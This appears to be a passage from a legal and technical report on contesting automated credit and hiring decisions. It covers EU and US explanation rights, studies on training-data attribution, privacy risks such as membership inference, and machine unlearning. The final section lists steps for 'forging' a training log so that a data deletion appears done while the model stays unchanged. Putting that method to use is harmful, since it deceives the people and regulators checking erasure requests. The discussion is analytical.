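The most detailed ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, despite the assessment that her finances were too weak.

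The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in 2019 but gave CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK then went to a second court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed:

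- the personal data about CK that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. The list would contain other people's data, and the Austrian court asked the Court of Justice how to deal with that.

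The Court of Justice confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's list. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, and the organisation must explain the system even if it is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the Austrian court found that the score the agency sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal, the agency also had to explain why.

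The words "actually applied" help someone contesting a decision because they rule out a general account of how credit models work. But the suggestion about different personal data describes an ordinary counterfactual explanation, from which the applicant would learn nothing about the 40 past loans whose removal would have changed her result.

An Austrian statute had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a trade secret. In the second half of the judgment, the Court of Justice held that national law can't decide the matter in advance like this. An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see.

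### Other people's training records

The right arguably extends to information about the bank's 20,000 past loans. The Court of Justice interprets "logic involved" broadly, as covering the use of "personal data and other data" to reach a result. It also says that the right's main purpose is to let people contest decisions effectively, and someone who suspects that the model learned from mislabelled loans can hardly do that without information about those loans. The Court also foresaw that the information might include other people's data.

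The argument against seems stronger to me—

every formulation of the duty in the judgment concerns the person's own data. The rule on secrets settles who may see information that the organisation already owes, and doesn't add to what it owes. The other people's data in CK's case were scores that the agency had produced with the finished formula, which would have helped her check it for consistency. Nobody had asked for the records from which the agency derived the formula. A file of 20,000 loans would also hardly be concise or intelligible.

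The applicant therefore probably can't use Article 15 to obtain the training records. She would have a better chance asking how the bank defined "default", which years and lenders the loans came from, and whether the bank knows of labelling errors. This information is arguably part of the procedure and principles, reveals nothing about any individual borrower, and would fit on a page. The judgment leaves open whether the bank has to provide it.

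If she has specific evidence of a fault, such as a former clerk's statement that the branch recorded late payments as defaults, she could ask a court to look at the files. The Court of Justice relied on its earlier ruling that a national court may require other people's data to weigh the interests involved. The national court may then give her whatever data she needs for an effective remedy. Data protection law therefore does not absolutely bar the use of past borrowers' records in a lawsuit. Whether she can demand them depends on each country's rules of evidence.

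Her own record is an exception. If she once had a loan from the same bank, her record may be among the 20,000, and she can ask to see it and have it corrected, like any other data about her. Other past borrowers have the same right over their records, but they have little reason to check them, and she doesn't know who they are.

The most direct route may be a complaint to the data protection authority. Article 58 of the GDPR lets the authority obtain all personal data and other information it needs for its tasks, which would cover identifiable training records. But its staff have a duty of secrecy, so the applicant might learn the authority's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

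### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a second right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

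The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems for checking creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, grading students and deciding on public benefits. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act is somewhat wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it covers any use of a system that can substantially influence the result. An applicant refused by a loan officer who reviewed her score could therefore be entitled to an explanation under the AI Act but not under Article 22. Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides the same right.

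The organisation that uses the system has to give the explanation. A bank that bought its model may never have held the training records, and it can describe the main elements of a refusal without knowing whether the labels were right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups that campaigned for the right, argues more hopefully that explanations could reveal biased data or poor validation, which people could then use in a complaint. That is a reasonable aim for the official guidelines BEUC is asking for, but it goes well beyond the wording of the article.

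### When Article 86 applies

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86. The amended timetable, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) likewise describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that had not yet started to apply and that the amendments left unchanged began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the right in Article 86 now formally applies.

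Article 86 may have no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, until 2 December 2027 for credit, employment and benefits. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already in use before that date, the Act applies to the organisations behind it only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. This rule covers systems in use today, so a bank that refuses someone credit now has a strong argument that it owes her nothing under Article 86. She could reply that lawmakers postponed other provisions by name, but not Article 86.

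Article 111(2) could also exempt older models after 2027. A bank might keep the same credit model for years, and it isn't clear whether retraining it on newer loans would count as a significant change in design. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, one of which would let organisations refuse or charge for access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might try to argue that a request for evidence in a loan dispute is abusive in this sense. According to White & Case, none of the amendments had become law by the summer of 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them.

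### What regulators can see

The AI Act gives regulators far more access than it gives the people affected. Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems where they need it for their work. They can also obtain source code, under stricter conditions. The technical documentation must describe where the training data came from and how they were labelled, but the duty to write it has been postponed to December 2027.

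Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documentation through the market surveillance authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the amended Article 77, the authority must request the documentation from the system's developer or user where necessary. An equality body investigating a complaint about biased labels could use it to learn how the developer produced the labels.

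The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, including many in which one company develops both a general-purpose model and the application built on it. It can act on a complaint, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data and documents. An order to keep them would help if the company was about to replace the model that made a disputed decision. But the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a rejected job applicant can't count on getting the evidence for her own case.

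### Credit refusals in the United States

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses an applicant to give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must be factors that the lender's system actually scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

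The Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with the data in a loan applicant's credit file. If a lender refuses her because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes, which the agency generally has to investigate within 30 days. This suits someone like Aisha, the mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio was wrong. But Stewart points out that an applicant still can't confirm that the lender calculated the ratio properly or find out whether correcting a disputed debt would change the decision.

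Neither law lets her dispute another borrower's record. A past borrower can correct a false default in his own file, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't require a lender to retrain a model it has already trained on the false label.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency has adopted rules for systems that replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will be able to ask for the purpose of the system, the logic behind its output and how the business used that output to make its decision about them, but businesses may leave out trade secrets. California's privacy statute also exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules will probably help a rejected job applicant more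 than a refused borrower.

Separate California rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This includes data used to develop or customise a system for the employer. The rules make it more likely that the training records still exist if a rejected applicant sues, but they don't entitle her to a copy.

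Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024. Under that version, an organisation that makes an adverse decision must state the main reasons, how far the system contributed, and the types and sources of data it used, but not the records themselves. It must also let the person correct wrong personal data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human. Legislators later postponed the start from February to June 2026 while they debated changing the law, so anyone relying on it should check which version applies to the decision.

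### Discovery, and two cases about secret scores

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In federal courts, the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. If the applicant claims that the model learned from discriminatory past decisions, the records of those decisions are relevant. A judge can protect trade secrets and borrowers' privacy by letting only lawyers and experts see the records. Discovery is the only route in US law that could regularly give an expert working for her access to training records. But it is slow and expensive, and it starts only after she has filed a lawsuit, usually with a lawyer's help.

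In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis contested his prison sentence because the Wisconsin judge had considered a risk score from a system called COMPAS. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score's validity because the developer kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and that the score was not the deciding factor. But it required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that the system compared defendants with a national sample that nobody had yet validated for Wisconsin.

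Loomis could check the facts about himself but not how the system used them. Stewart adds that Loomis also couldn't compare his treatment with that of similar defendants. The warning to judges about the national sample concerned other people's records and gave Loomis no way to show that the sample had distorted his own score.

Houston's school district used a private company's system to rate teachers by their students' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its formulas and code secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and let their due process claim go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could independently verify them.

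In the Houston case, the district had told teachers that it couldn't correct one teacher's score after a data error without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge was troubled that one wrong score could affect every other teacher's. A teacher's score could therefore depend on mistakes in her colleagues' data, which she had no way to inspect.

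The teachers' argument wouldn't work against the bank because it depended on the constitutional right to due process, which binds public bodies such as school districts but not private lenders. The judge also didn't order the company to reveal its secrets. He suggested that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy of relying on a secret system, which would protect future teachers but wouldn't show whether any past score was wrong.

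### What 168 cases show about access

Stewart's study of disputes over algorithmic decisions covers 19 countries and seven areas, including credit, employment and public benefits. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment or order for the challenger, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Not yet resolved |
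|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Only one challenge succeeded without access, and evidence had little to do with it. California's unemployment agency had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits, and it reversed course after public and political pressure.

All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms. The challengers had examined the algorithms in detail, but US law protects platforms from liability for much of what users post. A person can therefore have all the evidence and still lose because the law doesn't recognise the complaint. The same could happen to a loan applicant who proves that the bank's refusal depended on 40 past loans but can't name a rule the bank broke.

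Detailed explanations made little difference in these cases. Challengers who had access succeeded about equally often whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. The four who received detailed explanations but no access all failed, though four cases are very weak evidence. The study's counts are also inconsistent, with ten failures without access in one table and twelve in another.

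Besides the tendency of stronger cases to get access, Stewart lists other ways selection could have affected the gap between challengers with and without access. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and challengers drop cases when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Defendants may also settle to keep damaging evidence private. Government agencies and well-funded groups had access in all 85 of their resolved cases, and they would probably have won more often than other challengers anyway.

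The study's only coder recoded 50 of the cases two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47. That shows the coder was consistent, but not that anyone else would agree. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if their claims were vague. Vague claims tend to fail whatever makes them vague, so this rule may have produced part of the gap.

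The study supports the modest conclusion that people rarely win when they have nothing to examine. It had no separate category for training records.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes a right to test the system without filing a lawsuit. After an adverse decision, the person would have 30 days to request access to a test version. She could change details in her own application up to 50 times and see how her score changed. The organisation would have to use the model version that made the decision, and losing that version would count against the organisation. It wouldn't have to reveal the training data or the model's internal workings.

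In Stewart's example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. That result would give her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference. It wouldn't automatically reverse the rejection, because some details that reveal a person's age may also be relevant to the job.

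This goes further than the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. Both concern how different personal data would change a result, but with an explanation the organisation chooses which changes to report, and an employer is unlikely to report the effect of changing Maria's graduation year. Stewart thinks courts or regulators could read a right to test into the GDPR's existing wording, but it is still a proposal. One weakness is that an organisation could make the test version behave better than the real one. To counter this, Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently.

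The five-borrower example shows what such a test can and can't find. The applicant has an income of x = 1 and a score of −0.037, so the bank refuses her. If she enters a higher income, x = 2, the score falls to −0.074. If she enters a below-average income, x = −1, it rises to +0.037 and the bank approves her. Two or three queries are enough to show that the model gives higher scores to people who earn less, which is a good reason to ask for a review. But she can't learn from them that the pattern comes from borrowers D and E, or whether a clerk recorded D's loan wrongly. If both borrowers defaulted, the model has learned an odd pattern from accurate records.

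| Possible problem | Testing with altered inputs | Access to training records |
|---|---|---|
| The bank entered her income wrongly | Shows whether the right figure changes the result | Little help |
| The model marks down older applicants | Can show it directly | May show where the pattern came from |
| Clerks mislabelled loans to people like her | May show a strange pattern but not its cause | Can prove it, together with the original files |
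| Clerks throughout the bank recorded late payments as defaults | May show nothing unusual | Can prove it, together with the original files |
| The bank kept an unusually harsh model | Shows nothing about the models it rejected | Lets an expert train other models, if the bank also provides the code |

The fourth row is the clearest case for access to the records. If false default labels lower everyone's estimate by about the same amount, then higher incomes still raise the score, men and women with the same file still get the same result, and no change to her application produces a suspicious result. Yet her estimate might have been 0.81 instead of 0.77 if the labels had been correct. Kim and colleagues' experiments showed that tests that vary a person's details can also miss when a prediction depends on a few training labels.

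A right to test would still be the better one to create first. Testing is quick, she can do it without an expert, and it doesn't require the bank to hand over files about 20,000 strangers. A suspicious result would also give her a specific reason to ask a court or regulator to examine part of the training data, such as the defaulted loans to high earners. That request is easier to justify than one for all the data.

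## Can people use such evidence, and what does it reveal about others?

Access to the training records helps the refused applicant only if she, or someone acting for her, can understand them. Each record also describes another borrower, who has no part in the dispute and may not want a stranger to know about a default.

### How people react to past cases

Most of the user research concerns a much simpler record-based explanation, a past case that resembles the person's own. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared this style with three others. In one of its invented scenarios, an insurer refuses Sarah its cheapest car insurance and tells her about Claire, a customer of similar age and driving habits who had an accident the following year. The other three styles gave the weight of each feature, the change in Sarah's details that would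 have altered the result, or statistics for people in the same demographic groups.

When 325 people in the UK each saw one style of explanation or none, the style generally made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw all four styles for the same person. They rated the process as less fair when the explanation described a similar case, most consistently when compared with the style that named a change in the person's details. In interviews with 19 others, one participant objected that one employee's poor performance didn't mean another would also do badly.

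In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested the same four styles on a real logistic regression that predicted reoffending. Its data came from defendants scored by COMPAS, the system in the *Loomis* case. Each of 160 online workers judged six predictions, all explained in the same style. The case-based explanation gave the percentage of past defendants with identical files who had the predicted outcome. Participants rated predictions explained this way as slightly less fair than those explained in either of the two styles that described the model or data as a whole. The differences fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, even after the researchers controlled for participants' existing attitudes.

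One participant complained that the software had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom barely half had reoffended. The complaint was reasonable, because for 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had the predicted outcome.

An organisation that wants people to accept its decisions would see low fairness ratings as a failure, but a person contesting a decision is looking for reasons to doubt it. Nearly all the participants who questioned the underlying data had seen past cases or group statistics. Explanations of the individual case, including the case-based ones, also lowered fairness ratings more than general explanations did when the prediction would have changed if the defendant's race had been different.

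Su and colleagues, who developed wrapper boxes, respond to such findings by arguing that none of the case-based systems in these studies gave faithful explanations. They have a point, because Binns's team made up their cases, and Dodge's team looked up matching files although their model's predictions depended on all its training records. But a faithful explanation would not remove the objection to judging one person by what others did. An accurate list of 40 past loans would confirm that the bank had judged the applicant this way. Su's team have not tested wrapper boxes with users.

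In both studies, participants judged decisions about somebody else. They were not given a removal set or asked to use one to challenge a decision, so their ratings are weak evidence about whether the loan applicant could use her own removal set.

### Who wants to know about training data?

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, described the training data as a whole, including whom the data represented and what problems the data might have. According to *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, all 17 people in a first round of interviews liked the idea, and nine had not known that machine-learning systems could raise fairness issues. In a second study, Anik and Bunt showed 27 people explanations for four systems, some with balanced data and some with warning signs. Participants felt the explanations helped them think about how developers had trained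 the systems and mattered most when the stakes were high.

Such a summary could help the applicant decide whether to ask for more, but it wouldn't tell her which data affected her refusal. It could also falsely reassure her, because a well-balanced data set can still contain hundreds of wrong labels. Anik and Bunt acknowledge in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023) that such explanations can do harm as well as good.

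In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten professionals to find out what people want from data attribution. Six built machine-learning systems and four used them at work, for example in human resources or health care. None had heard of data attribution. The developers often blamed training data for their models' errors, while the users generally had little interest in the data or no time for them.

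They then asked 31 developers to imagine debugging a bird-identification app and a credit-scoring app, and to choose what an attribution tool should show them. In 64% of the choices, developers asked for ten records, the maximum, and nobody wanted only one or two. They disagreed about which records would be most useful. In the credit task, 42% wanted the records that mattered most if deleted, 42% those that mattered most if given extra weight, and 16% those that mattered most if relabelled.

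Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers are the main audience for attribution. That is a fair reading of their interviews, but no one they spoke to had been refused anything by a model. A refused applicant has a much stronger reason to care about the training data than an employee who uses a chatbot.

### Too many records to read

Removal sets usually contain far more than ten records, and often hundreds. If comparing a loan record with the original file takes ten minutes, checking 40 loans takes nearly seven hours and checking 300 takes 50 hours.

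An expert could reduce the work by checking 60 loans chosen at random from a set of 300. If 12 have wrong labels, the share of wrong labels in the set is probably between 10% and 30%, which is a good reason to make the bank check the other 240. The sample alone wouldn't show that the errors changed the decision, because the retraining check needs the actual corrections.

Loan records are also harder to read than essays or film reviews. A row with an income of $41,000, debts of $9,200, seven years of credit history and the label "defaulted" means little by itself. The applicant can't tell whether the borrower really defaulted or whether some unrecorded event explains the label. She would learn more from a pattern, such as 31 of the 40 loans coming from one branch in the same year.

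Su and colleagues describe a trade-off between complete and simple explanations. The organisation can list every record the model used for the decision, which may overwhelm the reader, or only some of them, which makes the explanation incomplete. It could also use a model that needs fewer records per decision, possibly with some loss of accuracy. For a partial list, Su's team suggest choosing records whose majority label matches the decision, so that the explanation doesn't appear to contradict it. This would be a bad rule in a dispute. If three of the applicant's five nearest past borrowers defaulted but the two closest repaid, she most needs to see those two, and the rule could leave them out.

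### Who could realistically use a trace?

A person could use this evidence without help if the set of training records is tiny and the records are easy to read, as with the student whose grade depended on a single essay. A loan applicant would need somebody to retrain the model and inspect the files. She could contribute knowledge that an expert lacks, such as that a local factory closed in the year when many of the borrowers defaulted.

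A union or advocacy group can pay for an expert once and use the findings for many people. It can also notice that members with similar files keep getting refused, which may point to a bad batch of labels. The Houston teachers challenged their scores through their union. But a group still has to get access, and it may choose cases that help its wider campaign over the case that matters most to a particular member.

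A regulator can compare one bank with another, but it is unlikely to spend weeks on a single refusal, and it may not be allowed to show the applicant what it found. A trace would be more useful to a regulator investigating a pattern of complaints.

The bank's own reviewer could start immediately, because the reviewer already has the model, the records and the original files, and can open those files without showing them to an outsider. But the bank has an interest in finding nothing. The most practical arrangement is probably for the reviewer to do the first trace under rules the bank has set in advance, and for an independent expert to repeat part of it if the applicant disputes the result.

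### Finding out whether someone is in the data

Suppose a man wants to know whether his neighbour once borrowed from the bank. If the bank trained a model on its borrowers' records, he could try to work out whether the neighbour's record was among them. Computer scientists call this *membership inference*. The usual method is to check how accurate the model is about a particular record, because many models fit their training records better than new ones. If the model is unusually accurate about the neighbour, his record was probably in the training data. For some data sets, such as records of patients with one disease, membership alone reveals something private.

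*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) examined whether explanations make it easier to tell if a person's data was used to train a model. Some feature-based explanations did for neural networks trained on shopping and hospital data with hundreds or thousands of features. On two data sets with far fewer features, attacks using the same kinds of explanation did no better than guessing. A feature-based explanation of a credit model with 20 features therefore probably reveals little about past borrowers.

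Explanations that return training records make it much easier to learn about other people in the data. A person's record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that person. Someone could therefore enter a neighbour's details, ask for the most influential records and look for one that matches. Removing the names wouldn't prevent this, because they already know the neighbour's details, and the match would also show them the neighbour's label.

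Shokri and colleagues tried this with every training record in three small data sets. They used logistic regression and measured influence by actually retraining the model. The table shows how often a record appeared in its own explanation.

| Data and group | Share of the data | Explanation lists 1 record | Lists 5 | Lists 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients, all | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
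| Children under ten | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| Income data, all | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% | 48% |
| Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| People under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish, all | 100% | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Photographs of birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

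Unusual records were often the most exposed. The children's records come from the same hospital data that Koh and Liang used to show how influential a few unusual records can be. Being unusual made those records easy to trace, and it also makes them easy to reveal. But each of the ten trials had 2,000 patients, only about four of them children, so the 100% figure is based on few cases.

The income data contain clear exceptions, since the explanations almost never revealed people under 20 and revealed Black people less often than average. Shokri and colleagues point out that only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 in the full data earned more than $50,000, so a model can predict their incomes well without relying on any one of their records. The risk of being revealed seems to depend more on how hard a person is to predict from other people's records than on whether they belong to a small group.

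In the five-borrower example, the model has only one weight, so D and E have the most influence whatever income an applicant enters. An explanation that lists the two most influential records will therefore always reveal D and E. Both defaulted, so the records that help the applicant most belong to the people disclosure could harm most.

As the data set grows, the share of records revealed falls, but slowly enough that the number of people revealed still rises. An attacker who can choose many test cases can also try to rebuild the data set. Shokri and colleagues' main method recovered 1,790 of 1,800 photographs, but only 4% to 5% of the people in the other two data sets. The number of records it recovers depends on the number of features, so it would probably recover only about 20 borrowers from a credit model with 20 features.

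A single applicant disputing one refusal cannot run such an attack. The risk would be greater if an organisation offered record-based explanations through a test version like the one Stewart proposes, so that version should return only scores.

### Ways to disclose less

The bank could give the applicant a summary of her removal set, with counts by branch, year, label and type of loan. She could use it to spot a suspicious pattern, but not to prove that any particular label is wrong. The summary would reveal little about most borrowers if the bank left out counts for very small groups.

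Synthetic stand-ins are invented records that resemble the real ones. They could show a refused applicant what kind of borrower counted against her, but nobody can check an invented borrower's label against an original file. Synthetic records are therefore better for explaining a refusal than for contesting it. A stand-in that copies a real borrower too closely also reveals much of what it was meant to hide.

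Showing the real files only to a court or an independent expert keeps the evidence intact. The expert could report, without identifying anyone, that six of the 40 labels were wrong and that correcting them changed the result. But the applicant would have to trust the expert's judgement, and might miss the chance to notice something the expert overlooked. A list of the general circumstances of the loans, without exact figures, would partly restore that chance. Expert review with such a list seems the best compromise for most loan disputes.

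Withholding only the most exposed records would be a poor compromise. Shokri and colleagues warn that this could leave minorities with worse explanations instead of less privacy. The decision about an applicant with an unusual file may depend heavily on the records of a few unusual past borrowers, which the bank would withhold.

### Differential privacy

A bank can also train its model in a way that limits how much any one record can matter. Differential privacy does this by adding carefully chosen random noise, usually during training. In its basic form, it guarantees that for every record z and every possible outcome,

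P(outcome, training on D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, training on D without z)

and that the same holds with the two data sets swapped. The probabilities are over the noise, and the bank chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means more privacy and usually less accuracy. Shokri and colleagues describe training models that are both accurate and private as a challenging problem, and note that nobody knew how the added randomness would affect explanations.

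With ε at 0.1, removing any one loan can change the applicant's chance of refusal by at most five percentage points. This limits what Black and Fredrikson call leave-one-out unfairness, so the applicant also benefits, because her loan can't depend much on one stranger's record. But it also leaves less to trace, since any single loan could have changed her chance of refusal only slightly, and an expert would need to retrain the model thousands of times to measure that change.

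The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of loans. For 40 loans, ε is effectively 40 times as large, and the limit rises from five percentage points to 96. So removing 40 loans could still reverse a refusal, although the expert would have to compare many training runs with and without them to separate their effect from the noise.

The guarantee covers the model and anything the bank calculates from the model alone. A trace also uses the original training records, so giving the applicant a list of 40 borrowers would expose them no matter how privately the bank had trained the model. The bank could also add noise to the influence scores, but the scores for individual loans would then be too unreliable to single any out. Errors that affect many records would be easier to find. If a branch recorded hundreds of late payments as defaults, those labels could still lower the applicant's estimate,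 and an expert with confidential access could correct them all and retrain the model.

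## What does deleting data achieve for someone who disputes a decision?

An expert who retrains the bank's model without 40 disputed loans is using deletion as a test, which doesn't require the bank to destroy anything. Deletion can also be a right, when a person asks an organisation to erase data about them, or a sanction, when a regulator orders a company to destroy data or a model.

| Use of deletion | Who can start it | What disappears | What it gives a refused applicant |
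|---|---|---|---|
| Test | An expert or reviewer with the data and code | Nothing permanently | Evidence of whether the records decided her case |
| Right | The person the data describe | That person's own data | Usually the same decision |
| Sanction | A regulator or court | Data, models or both | An end to the model's use, but no ruling on her case |

Erasure and sanctions can also prevent the test, because nobody can rerun the decision once the bank has destroyed the loan records or the model.

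### Erasing one's own record

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, has used them unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The right covers only data about the person who asks, so the applicant can't use it to remove other people's loan records. It also has exceptions, including one for data needed to bring or defend a legal claim.

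Most refused applicants have no record in the training data to erase, because the bank trained its model on finished loans rather than new applications. Erasing a new application would leave the model unchanged, and the applicant would lose the file that shows what the bank knew about her.

Suppose, though, that she once had a loan from the same bank. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to Be Forgotten*, use a standard result for the exact effect of deleting one record from a least-squares regression. If her features are the same now as they were then, the result simplifies to

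change in her own score = −h × r / (1 − h)

Here h is her record's leverage, and r is her old label (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) minus the model's estimate for her. With 20 features and 20,000 loans, the average leverage is about 0.001. If she repaid, r is 0.23, and erasing her record lowers her estimate by about 0.0002. If she defaulted, r is −0.77, and erasing it raises her estimate by about 0.0008. To gain the 0.03 she needs, her record would need a leverage of nearly 0.04, almost 40 times the average. Erasure could therefore help someone with a past default and a very unusual record who only just missed the threshold.

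In a small data set, however, deleting one person's record can change the decision. If borrower D from the five-borrower example applies again, his score is −0.111 and the bank refuses him. Without his old record, his score is +0.333 and the bank approves him. Deleting the record of borrower B, who repaid, would lower B's score from −0.074 to −0.261, because that record was some of the best evidence in B's favour.

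Even D might gain nothing. His default would probably still appear in his credit history, which the bank uses as an input when he applies. The bank may also have legal grounds for keeping the loan record. A neural network can depend more on single records than a regression does, but D couldn't tell in advance whether erasure would raise or lower his score.

Article 17 doesn't mention trained models. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that it could be illegal to keep using a model that relies on deleted data. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that policymakers, including the European Data Protection Board, are looking into how machine unlearning could help organisations comply with deletion requests.

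### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining without the erased records. If a credit model trains in seconds, the bank can retrain it from scratch. For larger models, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called SISA, which limits how much has to be retrained. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To erase a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it.

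If the bank split its loans into 20 parts of 1,000, erasing one loan would take about a twentieth of the usual work. Erasing 40 loans scattered at random would affect about 17 of the 20 parts, so it would still take most of the usual work. Splitting the loans also means each model learns from less data, which can make the predictions worse.

Approximate unlearning leaves the trained model in place and adjusts its parameters. One family of methods uses the influence formula, applied to the parameters themselves instead of to one applicant's score:

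new parameters = w + H⁻¹ × (sum of ∇Lᵢ(w) over the erased records)

In the five-borrower example, erasing D this way would leave a third of D's effect in the model, the same shortfall as in the influence estimate. Other methods don't use the curvature. Some continue training on the remaining records to try to gradually reduce the effect of the erased ones, some train the model to do worse on the erased records, and some subtract the parameter updates that the developer logged while training on those records.

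Certified unlearning adds a guarantee that limits how well an observer can tell the unlearned model from a model trained without the records. The limit comes from the inequality behind differential privacy, with a small allowance, δ, added to the right-hand side. When ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell the two models apart. The methods usually add random noise to achieve this, and most of the proofs require a convex loss.

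A faint trace of an old loan that remains after deletion may not matter much to a past borrower who wants privacy, but it could make the difference between a score of 0.79 and 0.81 for an applicant contesting a decision. The applicant should therefore ask for full retraining when the bank can afford it.

### Different data, same model

Suppose D asks the bank to erase his record, and the bank says it has. Developers of approximate methods usually count unlearning as successful if the new parameters are close to those that training without the record would have produced. Thudi and colleagues argue that this test fails because different data sets can produce the same model.

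D and E had the same income and both defaulted. If a sixth borrower, F, also had that income and defaulted, training on A, B, C, E and F would give the same weight as before, −1/27. The bank could leave its model unchanged and truthfully say that a dataset without D would have produced the same model.

Exact duplicates are less common in real data, but neural networks leave an organisation more room. Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of records, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average. An organisation that wants to fake a deletion can proceed as follows:

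1. Take the log of the original training run, which lists the parameters and the batch used at every step.
2. Find the steps whose batches contained the erased record.
3. For each one, search the other records for a batch that would have produced almost the same update.
4. Write the new batches into the log and leave the parameters alone.

Thudi and colleagues call this *forging* and report that it works for standard models and data sets. Demanding a log of the retraining does not rule out forging, because a checker who recomputes the steps has to accept the small mismatches that different hardware produces, and the forged steps can fall within that tolerance. Proofs of training were originally meant to stop outsiders who had only the finished model, whereas the organisation has the whole log and needs to change only a few entries.

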